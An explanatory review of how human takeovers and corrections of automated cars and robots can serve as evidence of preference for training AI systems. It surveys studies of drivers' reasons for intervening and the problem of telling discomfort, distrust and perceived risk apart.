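# Human Takeovers and Corrections as Evidence of Preference for Training AI Systems

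## What a takeover is and what it might tell a developer

People who use an automated system usually keep some power to overrule it. A driver can brake while the car is steering itself, and an office worker can stop a software agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) halfway through a job and rewrite its draft. Developers increasingly record these moments and train the next version of the system on them, assuming that a person who steps in has shown something about what they want. How much they have shown depends on why they stepped in, which the record seldom includes.

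Suppose a car is driving itself along a town street, controlling both steering and speed, while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. A lorry is parked half on the kerb ahead. The car begins to move out to pass it, and the driver presses the brake. The log records the time, position, speed and brake pressure.

Perhaps the driver braked because the gap to the lorry seemed too narrow. If the car was about to pass with a metre to spare and this driver prefers a metre and a half, the developer should widen the clearance, at least for this driver. But the driver may have been happy with the gap and doubted that the car had detected the lorry at all. If the car hadn't detected it, the fault is in the car's perception, and changing the clearance won't fix it. If it had, the driving needs no change, but a display showing the detected lorry might have stopped the driver from braking. Or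 the car may have detected the lorry and been about to leave plenty of room, but frightened the driver by approaching fast and moving out late. In that case, it should slow down earlier. The driver may also have hit the brake by accident, in which case the developer should discard the record.

A developer who mistakes a slipped foot for a wish for more room will end up with a car that swings towards the oncoming lane whenever it meets a parked lorry. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this problem in a driving simulator. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, they tested a speed-control function that adjusted itself after each drive by learning from every intervention the driver had made, including accidental ones. Drivers whose accidental interventions had changed the function's behaviour found the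 changes difficult and irritating to undo.

The same problem arises outside driving. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late, and the failure alone doesn't show which. With a takeover, part of the cause is what the person was thinking, which no sensor records. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) considered vehicle data alone too ambiguous to show drivers' reasons, so they had the commuters in their study explain each intervention aloud.

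### Takeovers, corrections and the limits of a design

A *takeover* happens when a person takes control from a system acting on its own. A *correction* is anything a person does or says to change a system's behaviour or output, whether or not they take control. Braking for the lorry is both a takeover and a correction. Turning the car's set speed down by 5 km/h or telling a software agent to redo a table is only a correction. Where the difference does not matter, *intervention* means either one. Schwager and colleagues use the word in much the same way, counting changes of set speed as well as presses of the pedals.

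Much of the driving literature uses "take-over" more narrowly. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers and found that research had concentrated on one type of transition, in which the car asks the driver to resume control within a limited time. Some authors used the word only for that case, while others used it for any change of control. The narrow sense excludes the driver who brakes for the lorry without being prompted, which is the case that matters most for learning preferences.

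Whether a takeover was required depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. The usual standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from the engineers' association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so the same car can operate at different levels during one trip.

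At Level 1 the system controls either speed or steering. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, is a Level 1 feature. At Level 2 the system controls both, like the car in the lorry example. At both levels the driver has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the driving. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes this as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is on, and the person may stop supervising but has to respond when it issues a request to intervene. Levels 4 and 5 do not depend on anyone stepping in, but a Level 4 system, unlike a Level 5 one, works only under certain conditions.

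Those conditions make up the *operational design domain*, the circumstances for which the manufacturer designed a driving system, such as particular kinds of road, weather or times of day. SAE International gives the example of a cruise control meant for motorway-type roads in fair weather. A *mandatory takeover* is one that the design requires because the system has reached its limits. For example, ordinary adaptive cruise control reacts to the vehicle ahead but not to a car with right of way at a junction, so a driver who brakes to give way makes a mandatory takeover. In a *voluntary takeover*, the person takes over although the system could have handled the situation as designed, as when a driver presses the accelerator because the car takes a bend more slowly than they like.

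The distinction comes from *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016), which classifies changes of control by whether the change is required, who initiates it and who has control afterwards. These are separate questions, so a takeover can be mandatory even if the driver initiates it without a request from the car. A Level 3 system monitors its own limits and issues a request as it nears them, which leaves a trace in the log. Simpler systems often cannot detect that they have left the conditions they were designed for, so the driver has to notice. In SAE's table of roles, the driver at Levels 1 and 2 performs the whole driving task "whenever required or desired", and the log may not show which of these reasons led the driver to brake.

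Some cases fall between the two. Suppose the car was on the right kind of road in good weather, but its camera had missed the lorry. The system is designed to handle parked lorries, but this time the car would have hit one. Schwager and colleagues treat corrections of faulty map or sensor data as a separate class, which seems right. The driver's braking is then good evidence of a fault and very poor evidence of how large a gap the driver prefers.

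### Why developers want the data

In machine learning, a *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its next action. Nowadays it is usually a trained neural network, which here would take in camera images and the current speed and output steering and braking commands. A *reward function* gives a numerical score for how good a situation or an action is, and the system is trained to increase that score. In the lorry example, it might add points for progress down the street and subtract them for passing too close.

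*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce what a person did in the same situation. It needs examples, and the policy also learns any flaws in them. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy instead tries actions, receives scores for them, and shifts towards those that scored well. This can work without examples, but someone has to supply a score that matches what people want, and it is hard to write a formula for something like "a comfortable way to pass a lorry".

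A developer can use a takeover with either method, treating the driver's path round the lorry as an example to copy or the press of the brake as a penalty on what the car was doing just before. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview of his group's work at the University of Southern California, Bıyık says that existing methods typically do one or the other, and objects that both leave out the person's reasoning about when and how to step in.

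Intervention data is appealing partly because it takes little extra effort to collect. According to Bıyık, the standard way to fit a general-purpose robot model to a new task is to collect hundreds of demonstrations, usually from an expert who operates the robot remotely. Asking people which of two behaviours they prefer is much easier on them, but each answer carries so little information that the robot may need even more answers than demonstrations. Interventions arise in ordinary use. Someone whose kitchen robot is about to spill something will stop it whether or not anybody is collecting data. The person still has to watch the robot, as in any supervised trial, but a driver at Level 1 or 2 has to be attentive anyway.

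Takeover data also covers situations that the system itself gets into. A competent driver demonstrating how to pass a parked lorry never ends up two metres behind it at full speed, so the demonstrations don't show how to get out of that position. A policy trained on them may well end up there, because each small error takes it further from the situations in its examples, and its next error is then likely to be larger. Takeovers cluster in these unfamiliar situations, so they supply the missing examples for this particular policy's mistakes, which a developer could not easily have listed beforehand.

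People may not want an automated car to drive as they do, even though it would be convenient to record their manual driving and have the car copy it. In their simulator study, Schwager and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which drivers preferred an automated style close to their own and two in which drivers preferred a more defensive one. The question remains unsettled. A takeover avoids part of the problem because the driver is reacting to the automated car's behaviour and was willing to let it drive until that moment.

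### Choices as evidence

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose instead of what they say, an approach called *revealed preference*. It goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1938 article *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*. Economists had explained purchases by assuming that shoppers maximise utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could observe. Samuelson wanted a theory of demand based on purchases alone.

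Samuelson's central assumption was that shoppers choose consistently. Suppose a shopper buys basket *a* at prices *p*, when a different basket *b* would have cost no more (*p·b* ≤ *p·a*). If the same shopper buys *b* on another day, at prices *q*, then *a* must have cost more than *b* that day (*q·a* > *q·b*). With enough receipts, an observer can check whether the shopper's purchases meet this condition and begin to rank the baskets without asking the shopper anything. In 1938 Samuelson wrote that the shopper "selects" one basket over another. He introduced the phrase "revealed preference" ten years later.

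In the lorry example, the two baskets correspond to letting the car carry on and taking over. The driver could have done either and took over, so on this view the driver preferred taking over. Concluding that the driver prefers a wider gap requires further assumptions, not least because the shopper can inspect both baskets, while the driver compares braking with a guess at what the car was about to do.

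### What a record holds

A log of supervised driving or a supervised robot contains three easily confused pieces of information: that the person stepped in, what they did next, and where they left the system alone.

The *takeover decision* is the person's decision about whether and when to step in. The timing is informative because a driver who brakes sixty metres short of the lorry and one who brakes at ten metres differ in what they will tolerate or in what they expect the car to do. Bıyık points out that people often stop a robot because they expect an error, before any error has occurred. A developer who looks for a mistake in the seconds before such a takeover may find only good driving.

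The *corrective action*, meaning what the person does with the controls or to the output after stepping in, can narrow down the reasons for the takeover. If the driver steers round the lorry on a wider line than the car had planned, it becomes more likely that the driver wanted more room. If the driver slows almost to a halt and then follows the planned line exactly, the gap was probably never the problem. If the driver touches a pedal and releases it at once, their foot may have slipped. These clues aren't conclusive. Even when the purpose of the corrective action is clear, it is an imperfect model for the car to copy, because people react late and then overcorrect. For this reason, Schwager and colleagues blend the driver's speeds with the system's own instead of replaying them.

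Some training methods count the stretches in which the person did not intervene as positive examples, on the assumption that the behaviour was good enough for the person to accept. A 2024 study by Schwager and colleagues offers some support for this. Of the 17 commuters questioned, 13 agreed that they were satisfied with the speed control outside the situations where they had intervened, three were neutral and one disagreed. The question was general and was asked at the end of a week's driving, and the participants all came from within Porsche, which makes the system. Even so, the answers suggest that drivers who leave the car alone are usually reasonably content. Not intervening need not mean more than that, since irritation too slight to make a driver press the pedal goes unrecorded.

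The inference also requires that the person was watching. Bıyık says explicitly that an absence of intervention counts as approval only where the human is present and able to intervene. An SAE level doesn't show whether the driver was watching, because the levels describe the role a person is supposed to fill, and a driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Lu and colleagues, who set out to describe what drivers are actually doing, include a separate variable for this, running from 0 for someone asleep at the wheel to 1 for someone fully aware of the situation. Few logs contain such a number, so if the car passes a lorry with a hand's breadth to spare while the driver is looking at a phone, the log shows no intervention, just as it would for a driver who watched the whole manoeuvre and liked it.

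## The reasons drivers give for taking over

In a 2024 study, Schwager and colleagues asked Porsche commuters why they had taken over and collected more than 3,000 answers. Other researchers have interviewed drivers long after the event or tried to work out their reasons from video. The reasons these studies report differ a good deal, partly because the studies used different cars and methods.

### A week of commuting

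The commuters used a speed-control function that Porsche already sells. It is a Level 1 feature, so the driver steers. The function takes speed limits and the shape of the road from a map, and checks the limits with a camera that reads traffic signs. It slows down for bends, turns and roundabouts, and keeps its distance from the vehicle in front. It doesn't react to red lights or to cars with right of way.

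Each participant drove a test car to and from work for a week. They were to leave the function on as much as possible, take over whenever they felt the need, and then hand control back. Schwager and colleagues chose people who already knew both the function and the route, because newcomers in earlier trials had driven cautiously and needed time before they began correcting the function. They also favoured rural commutes, because the function does little on a motorway except keep its distance, and town traffic would have interrupted it constantly.

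Twenty-six people took part, and 17 remained after the researchers discarded data with poor annotations or faulty logging. Those 17 drove 4,334 km in 92.8 hours and intervened 3,335 times, or once every 1.7 minutes. The count includes changes of set speed. It also includes switching the function back on after a long stop, which few people would call a takeover.

After each intervention, the driver recorded a voice note on a smartphone mounted in the car. The note was supposed to describe what the driver had done with the controls, the situation, the reason for intervening and, if the reason was a personal preference, what the car should have done instead. The researchers turned the notes into labels by hand. Where a note was missing or incomplete, they filled in the reason if the vehicle data made it obvious and otherwise marked it as unknown.

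One example comes from a winding road. The driving function slowed to well below the speed limit to make the bends comfortable, and in the second bend the driver pressed the accelerator. After the bend, the driver handed control back and recorded a note, which became four labels: accelerator pedal, curve, personal preference, higher speed wanted. Without the note, a developer would have seen only that the driver accelerated in a bend. The data could have looked the same if the map had wrongly shown the bend as tighter than it was.

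Some participants drove much further than others and intervened more, so Schwager and colleagues calculated the percentage of each driver's interventions that fell under each reason, then averaged those percentages across the 17 drivers. On average, 53.7% of a driver's interventions came from personal preference, 27.7% from limits of the system's design and 12.3% from wrong map or sensor data, while 2.3% were unintentional. The rest had unknown reasons or fitted none of these groups.

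About a quarter of all interventions came from drivers' preferences about speed on straight roads. In 64.1% of these, the driver used a lever to set a speed slightly above the legal limit, and in another 21.0% the driver exceeded the limit with the accelerator. So in roughly a fifth of all interventions, the driver wanted to go faster than the law allows. That preference is clear enough, but intervention data cannot determine whether a manufacturer should train a car to satisfy it.

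Speed in or before bends, turns and roundabouts made up another 14.4%. Drivers mostly agreed about roundabouts, with 32.0% of the interventions in this group made to go faster there and only 3.5% to go slower. They were split on turns, with 21.2% made to go slower and 21.0% to go faster. A developer who averaged the requests about turns would conclude that the speed was already right, which would satisfy neither group of drivers.

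The drivers also differed in what they corrected. Two of the 17 never set a speed above the limit, and only three ever used the lever to set one below it. Six drivers made over 80% of the interventions that delayed braking for a lower speed limit ahead. Changing the function for everyone to suit those six would probably have made it worse for most of the others, who seemed content with how it braked. Some of these differences may come from the roads, since a driver whose commute has no roundabouts can't correct how the car handles them.

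Mandatory takeovers were mostly as expected from the design. Of those the researchers attributed to traffic, 47.2% involved braking to give way and 24.7% braking at red lights. The wrong-data group is more varied. Among interventions that corrected the function's data about the vehicle ahead, the function had missed a vehicle in nearly half and picked the wrong one, such as a car standing at the roadside, in 22.3%. Schwager and colleagues have since reported that neural networks can separate the mandatory from the voluntary interventions in these data. That would help a developer without voice notes, although someone still has to label the network's training examples.

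### Interventions and satisfaction

At the end of the week, all 17 drivers agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less. They also rated their general satisfaction on a five-point scale. Schwager and colleagues compared these ratings with how often each driver had intervened, using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two orderings match. Drivers who intervened more times per minute tended to be less satisfied (correlation −0.60, p = 0.011).

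Inside the operational design domain, the correlation was −0.53 (p = 0.029). Outside it, the correlation was −0.32 (p = 0.22), which was not statistically significant. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers are more lenient when they know the system wasn't designed for a situation. That is plausible, and it would make voluntary interventions a better guide to satisfaction than mandatory ones. But with 17 people, either correlation could easily be off by 0.3 or more, so the two may not really differ. The direction of causation is also unclear, since correcting the car every two minutes may irritate people, or people who dislike the function may be quicker to correct it.

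The study's labels include no class for distrust, which is a larger gap for anyone interested in why people take over. If a driver braked before a roundabout because they doubted that the car would slow down, the takeover might well have been labelled as personal preference. There may have been few such cases, since the participants worked for the manufacturer and knew the function well. Drivers less familiar with it might have produced many more. The drivers also did all the steering, so the data can't show how much room people want a car to leave when it passes a parked lorry.

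### What Tesla owners say

Tesla owners often cite distrust as a reason for taking over. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) analysed video-call interviews with 103 users of two Level 2 systems: Autopilot, which Tesla owners use mainly on motorways, and Full Self-Driving Beta, a pre-release system that also drives on ordinary streets. The interviewer asked whether people disengaged the systems, and why.

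Many drivers took over because they expected the car to fail. One driver, describing a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic, said "I'm just not willing to find out" whether the car would accelerate properly. Because the driver took over, no one could see what the car would have done. Nordhoff and De Winter accept that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. Another driver thought the car would probably get through corners safely but objected that "it doesn't drive like me". A third was fairly sure the car would stop behind slowing traffic, but braked first about 80% of the time because the car braked so late.

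The first driver doubted that the car would cope, while the other two thought it probably would but disliked how it handled the situation. In a log, all three could appear as a person pressing a pedal shortly before the car would have acted.

Some of the other reasons had little to do with how the car was driving. Several people switched the automation off because they enjoy driving, particularly on mountain roads. One took over when first in line at traffic lights, to accelerate harder than Autopilot would. Others were in a hurry. Tired drivers sometimes preferred to drive themselves because supervising Full Self-Driving Beta was more work than driving.

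Some drivers also took over because of how other people might react. One driver turned the system off after seeing a woman on a corner with her dog. The driver thought the car would probably not hit her, but might turn so clumsily that she would wonder who was driving. Another took over whenever someone was following closely, for fear of angering them. Several men said their wives would not tolerate the system, and one interviewee avoided using it with passengers because a sudden correction might upset them. A driver like this might take over with family in the car but not when alone on the same road, even if the car drove identically both times. Takeovers prompted by embarrassment or passengers' unease can still point to real faults, such as jerky steering or hesitation at a junction, but to use them the developer would need to know who else was there.

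Drivers also took over while testing new software. One owner tried each release on the same stretches of road and, if it failed badly on one of them a few times, stopped using it there until the next release. A developer who compared two releases by counting takeovers in their first week would therefore partly be measuring how keen owners were to test them. Other takeovers were unintentional, and the car's design made them more likely. Autopilot requires drivers to apply a little force to the steering wheel to show they are attentive, and several people had applied too much and switched it off by mistake, sometimes in the middle of a bend.

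The interviews show that all these motives exist, but not how common they are. Nordhoff and De Winter list every reason that came up at least five times but give no frequencies. They also count a lasting decision not to use the system as disengagement, so some answers don't describe takeovers. They recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and the interviewees were 91% men and 30% engineers. People who volunteer to try unfinished driving software on public roads are presumably more eager to test it than the average owner.

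Memory probably explains some of the contrast with the Porsche commuters. People remember the car swerving towards a building, but few would think to mention raising the set speed by 3 km/h. Drivers record voice notes soon after they act, so the notes include these small adjustments. But the notes are still explanations given after the act, and a driver who braked in alarm may sincerely report a preference for lower speeds.

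### Reasons inferred from video and vehicle data

Most studies of everyday driving lack the driver's explanation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used several cameras in each car to record 122 people driving partly automated cars on ordinary roads, and others have since searched those recordings for takeovers. *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) examined Tesla's system, and *Driver behavior and the use of automation in real-world driving* (Gershon, Seaman and colleagues, 2021) examined Super Cruise, Cadillac's hands-free system for motorways. Schwager and colleagues cite both for the finding that drivers disengage the automation far more often than the system prompts them to.

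According to Schwager and colleagues' summary, Gershon's team annotated 428 disengagements by 14 drivers. They sorted the driver-initiated ones by the level of the driver's decision into strategic takeovers (such as leaving the motorway), manoeuvre takeovers (such as overtaking) and control takeovers (such as adjusting the car's position in its lane). Nordhoff and De Winter cite the same study as evidence that drivers often take over to do something the automation can't, such as passing a slower car, when they are in no immediate danger.

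Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover context matters*, used an algorithm to group 739 takeovers by eight Tesla and eight Cadillac drivers according to their similarity. The researchers called the four resulting groups normal, braking, accelerating and evasive. These names describe what the drivers did, not why they did it. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* draws on 290 takeovers classed as non-critical, which rules out emergencies but almost no other reason.

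A much larger collection has the same difficulty. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models, mostly in North America, and classified each one by what was visible around the time of the takeover. The driver was turning in 4,192 cases, changing lanes in 2,581 and stopping for traffic lights or signs in 3,090. In another 6,329 cases (38%), the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle, and 254 were unusual or unclear. So in 60% of cases, the driver was carrying out a manoeuvre that the system may not have been able to do, and the takeover is probably not evidence about the system's driving style.

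Even these visible categories were hard to apply consistently. When the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, 79.4% of the new labels matched the originals. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.53. Agreement about the driver's motives would surely have been lower.

Wang and Zhou's 38% can't be compared directly with the 53.7% of Porsche interventions that came from preference, because the two studies count different things. Wang and Zhou include only events in which the assistance switched off, which excludes changes of set speed. Changes of set speed on straight roads were close to a fifth of the Porsche interventions, and without them, preference accounts for roughly 43% of the remaining interventions. The Porsche function also slows down for turns automatically, which many of the systems in the American data do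 not. The share of takeovers that express a preference therefore depends on what the car can do and what the researchers count, so a developer can't apply the Porsche percentages to another system.

Video helps identify faults in perception. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 cases that their software had flagged as potentially dangerous, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, a vehicle visible in the video was missing from the logged data, appeared in it late or didn't match it. A driver who brakes at such a moment is probably reacting to the danger, and the mismatch gives the developer a place to start looking for the fault. But the logs don't establish which component failed, because they don't record which vehicle a factory-fitted system was tracking.

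Adding a camera that faces the driver has not solved the problem either. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the road, the cabin and the vehicle's signals around 1,793 takeovers by 150 drivers. They trained models to predict a takeover from the seconds before it, withholding every pedal and steering-wheel signal that would have shown that the driver was taking over. All the models did barely better than a guess based only on how common takeovers were. Predicting a takeover is harder than explaining one afterwards, and better models may find clues that these missed. For now, the result gives little encouragement to developers hoping to infer drivers' reasons from cameras alone.

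### When the driver may look away

At Level 3, people no longer have to watch the road. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, tested whether they take over only when the car asks. The participants were eight professional assessors from the Dutch driving-test authority. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead. A hidden driver in front imitated a Level 3 traffic-jam system, staying in lane and driving no faster than 60 km/h. The assessors could take control by pressing two buttons, and they thought aloud during the drive.

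The assessors took over 43 times without a request. Often they thought that the car was too slow for the surrounding traffic or had left such a large gap that others would cut in. "I don't feel we are flowing well with the traffic", one said. Like the Porsche commuters, they were objecting to how the system drove in the conditions it was meant for. They also took over to let others merge or to leave the motorway. The researchers had told them that the system would not follow the route, so they had to take over to exit even though the car issued no request.

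So voluntary takeovers can happen at Level 3, but this experiment can't show how often. Three of the four experimenters tended to let situations escalate, such as by letting a large gap open up, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues say this led to many of the unprompted takeovers. They used a language model to pick out themes from the transcripts and did not count the reasons. The assessors who took part were also unusually watchful. They were allowed to look away, but mostly kept checking the traffic as if they were using a Level 2 system. An ordinary owner reading messages in a traffic jam would not notice the gap, so would have no reason to object to it.

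### What each reason would justify changing

Drivers' explanations can't fully separate a dislike of the car's driving from a fear that it will fail. Researchers need experiments that vary the driving style or the driver's trust to do that. A developer who does know the reason can still decide what to change and what to leave alone. The percentages in the table are the rebalanced shares from Schwager and colleagues and apply only to the Porsche function. The other reasons come mainly from the Tesla interviews, which give no shares.

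| Reason for stepping in | Example | What a developer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Preference about speed, timing or distance (53.7%) | The driver accelerates in a bend that the car takes slowly | The setting for that driver in that kind of situation, within the law; the setting for everyone only if most drivers want the same thing |
| Limit of the system's design (27.7%) | The driver brakes at a red light | Nothing in the present driving style; a new feature might remove the need |
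| Wrong map or sensor data (12.3%) | The car slows for a vehicle standing at the roadside and the driver accelerates | The map or the perception software |
| Accident (2.3%) | The driver turns the wheel too hard while showing that they are attentive | Nothing in the driving; perhaps the force needed to switch the system off |
| Doubt that the car will cope | The driver brakes before the car has begun to | The fault, if a simulation shows that the car would have failed; otherwise the display, or how early the car brakes |
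| Wrong route | The car heads for a turning that the driver doesn't want | The navigation |
| Embarrassment or concern for other road users | The car hesitates at a junction with traffic waiting behind | Hesitant or abrupt manoeuvres near other people |
| Passengers' unease | The driver switches the system off with family aboard | An optional gentler mode, leaving the driver's usual settings as they are |
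| Hurry | The driver is late and the car is cautious | At most, an optional brisker mode |
| Enjoyment of driving | The driver wants to drive a mountain road | Nothing |
| Trying out a new release | The owner repeats a test route after an update | Any faults the test exposes; the developer should leave these trips out when comparing how often people take over |

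## Separating discomfort, distrust and perceived risk

Three motives for taking over are particularly easy to confuse. *Discomfort* is a dislike of how the ride feels, for example when the car brakes sharply or moves to the side late. *Distrust* is a belief that the system can't do what the situation requires or can't be relied on to do it. *Perceived risk* is a judgement of how dangerous the present moment is, whatever the real danger.

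Discomfort, distrust and perceived risk can each occur without the others. Suppose the car always brakes hard behind a parked lorry and then passes it with plenty of room. A driver who has seen this many times may feel safe and trust the car, yet still dislike the braking. Another driver may suspect that the car hasn't detected the lorry, but stay calm because the lorry is still 200 metres away. If a van pulls out of a side street without warning, even a driver who trusts the car completely will think the situation is dangerous.

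One motive for taking over often leads to another. A driver who suspects that the car has not detected a lorry will feel in more danger as the lorry gets closer, and late braking can be both unpleasant and alarming. This makes it hard to measure one motive separately from the others.

### Measuring the three motives

Most researchers measure discomfort, distrust and perceived risk with questionnaires whose questions overlap. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (Avetisyan, Abolarin et al., 2025) used a trust scale that includes risk and a perceived-risk scale that includes reliability, so the two scores agree partly because their questions overlap. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle et al., 2024) measured comfort and trust with separate questionnaires, but both include questions about predictability.

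A score given after the drive also doesn't show when the person became uneasy. Some researchers therefore have people report their feelings continuously with a hand controller. Some studies have used these devices to measure comfort, and others to measure perceived risk. The device records only a number, so what it measures depends on what the researchers told people to report.

Continuous ratings are hard to collect. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from simpler ones. The researchers showed 2,164 people short clips of motorway events, such as a car merging and then braking hard, and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment in each clip. From the 141,628 ratings, they reconstructed a curve of perceived risk for each event. They took the typical shape of its rise and fall from a simulator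 study in which 25 people had rated risk continuously, and its timing from the script of the event. On nine simulator events they had set aside for testing, the reconstructed curves matched the continuous ratings fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.72.

In most events, perceived risk rose around the manoeuvre and then fell more slowly. So a driver who brakes a few seconds after a van has cut in may still be reacting to the van, even if the car has already restored the gap. A developer who looks only at the gap at the moment of braking would conclude that the driver wants an unusually long gap.

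Physiological signals can help with timing but are much less useful for identifying a motive. In the simulator study, changes in pupil size came about 0.4 seconds before changes in perceived risk, and changes in heart rate came about 2.5 seconds after. The peak in either signal had no statistically significant relationship with the peak in perceived risk, although nine events are too few to rule one out. Avetisyan and colleagues found that people's hearts beat faster when they watched an automated car make errors, but their skin conductance, another common sign of arousal, didn't change measurably. Neither heart rate nor skin conductance would show whether a driver was frightened or exasperated.

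Gaze is ambiguous too. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a car that asks its driver to look at roadworks. If the driver looks up, it may mean they have understood the situation or only that they are doing as asked.

A developer who has only a driving log can still estimate how dangerous the moment would have looked to most people. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023) presents a formula based on how difficult a potential collision would be to avoid, and He and colleagues trained a neural network to predict people's perceived-risk curves from the movements of the vehicles. If such a model estimates low risk when the driver braked, discomfort or distrust becomes a more likely explanation. However, the estimate describes an average viewer. He and colleagues had 200 to 300 people rate each event, and all the events took place on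 motorways, so a nervous driver in a town may perceive the risk very differently. Surprise also adds to perceived risk, as the 2023 paper notes, and a developer can't tell from vehicle movements alone whether the driver saw the other vehicle coming.

### Changing how the car drives

*Assessing Drivers' Trust of Automated Vehicle Driving Styles* (2021) describes a simulator experiment with a fully automated car at four types of intersection, with or without a stop sign and with or without crossing traffic. The car drove in a conservative, moderate or aggressive style, and drivers pressed a pedal when they were dissatisfied. They pressed the accelerator more often and harder with the conservative style, and the brake more often and harder with the aggressive style. The difference between the car's style and the driver's own affected how often drivers pressed the brake, but had little effect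 on how hard they pressed it.

These presses are a doubtful measure of trust, although the paper presents them as one. This is especially true of the accelerator, since someone may press it because the car is moving too slowly at an empty crossing, without doubting that the car can get across. The presses are better evidence about driving style, since they changed in the expected direction when the style changed.

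Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Drivers trust, acceptance, and takeover behaviors in fully automated vehicles*, also asked drivers about their feelings and their reasons. They used a questionnaire to select 16 aggressive and 16 defensive drivers, then assigned half of each group to an aggressive car and half to a defensive one. In the simulated town, the aggressive car averaged 52 mph and the defensive car averaged 45 mph, which was the speed limit. The aggressive car also got much closer to slow vehicles before braking. Drivers could take over by pressing a button, although either car would have completed every scenario without crashing.

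| Driver and car | Trust (1–7) | Comfort (0–8) | Feeling of safety (0–8) | Takeovers per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive driver, defensive car | 6.13 | 6.63 | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| Defensive driver, aggressive car | 4.75 | 4.00 | 3.88 | 3.00 |
| Aggressive driver, aggressive car | 5.88 | 6.50 | 5.88 | 2.00 |
| Aggressive driver, defensive car | 5.00 | 5.75 | 5.88 | 2.75 |

The two mismatched groups took over about equally often, at 3.00 and 2.75 times per driver, but for different reasons. Defensive drivers in the aggressive car said they felt uncomfortable, unsafe or anxious. Aggressive drivers in the defensive car felt exactly as safe as those in the aggressive one, and took over because they wanted to go faster, accelerate harder or drive themselves. Their driving supports this, since aggressive drivers made all 16 takeovers on open, straight road and in 13 of them then drove faster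 than the car had been going.

Each group had eight drivers, so one or two people can change the averages a lot. Two aggressive drivers made 12 of those 16 takeovers in the defensive car, which was more than half of their group's total. The defensive drivers' trust, comfort and feeling of safety were all lower in the aggressive car, but the experiment changed speed, braking and distance together, so it can't separate these motives for taking over.

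Ma and Zhang also modelled how these ratings related to takeovers. Drivers who found the car's driving more acceptable took over less. Trust was related to takeovers only through acceptance, which makes sense if people sometimes take over from a car they trust because they dislike how it drives. But drivers gave these ratings after each block of scenarios, so a takeover may have influenced the rating.

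### Doubt about what the car has detected

Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that closely resembled the parked lorry example, reported in *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?* At the Japan Automobile Research Institute, they put 23 of the institute's own researchers in a simulated Level 3 car that had to use the oncoming lane to pass a stopped vehicle. Each participant faced 12 versions of the scene. The system could handle all of them, but the participants didn't know this, and they took over in 57 of the 276 trials.

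Participants made 34 of these takeovers when an oncoming car was approaching from far away, 15 when oncoming cars were close together and eight when the lane was clear. Each situation included 92 overtakings. Nearby traffic was the more immediate hazard, so perceived risk alone doesn't explain the pattern well. Participants said they doubted that the system had detected the distant car, which suggests distrust.

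Impatience may also have contributed. The automated car stopped and waited for the distant car to go by, and some participants said they would take over when the system was too slow or cautious. Muslim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people took over because the system's driving seemed unsafe, not because they wanted to attempt something the system classified as dangerous. The complaints about detection support this conclusion but don't rule out impatience in every case. On the approach to the stopped vehicle, some participants took over because the car was too far back and others because it was too close.

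Overall, 12 of the 23 participants expressed confidence in the system, nine felt generally safe but were uneasy at certain points, and two had concerns about safety. Even if those two had taken over in every scenario, they would account for only 24 of the 57 takeovers. At least 33 must therefore have come from participants who were confident in the system or felt generally safe. Participants' average trust in automated vehicles also rose during the experiment, from 3.69 to 4.56. A developer who treated every takeover as a sign of no confidence in the system would have misjudged most of these participants.

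The experiment also suggests that people aren't always content when they leave the car alone. After each scenario, Muslim and colleagues asked participants whether they had wanted to take over. The car completed 219 overtakings without interruption, and in 108 of them the participant had wanted to step in but hadn't. This is much less encouraging than the result from the Porsche commuters, most of whom said they were satisfied with the function when they weren't intervening. The participants in Japan were experts whom the researchers had just prompted to think about taking over, so ordinary drivers would probably report fewer cases of holding back. Even so, a training method that counts every uninterrupted overtaking as approval could be wrong about a large share of them.

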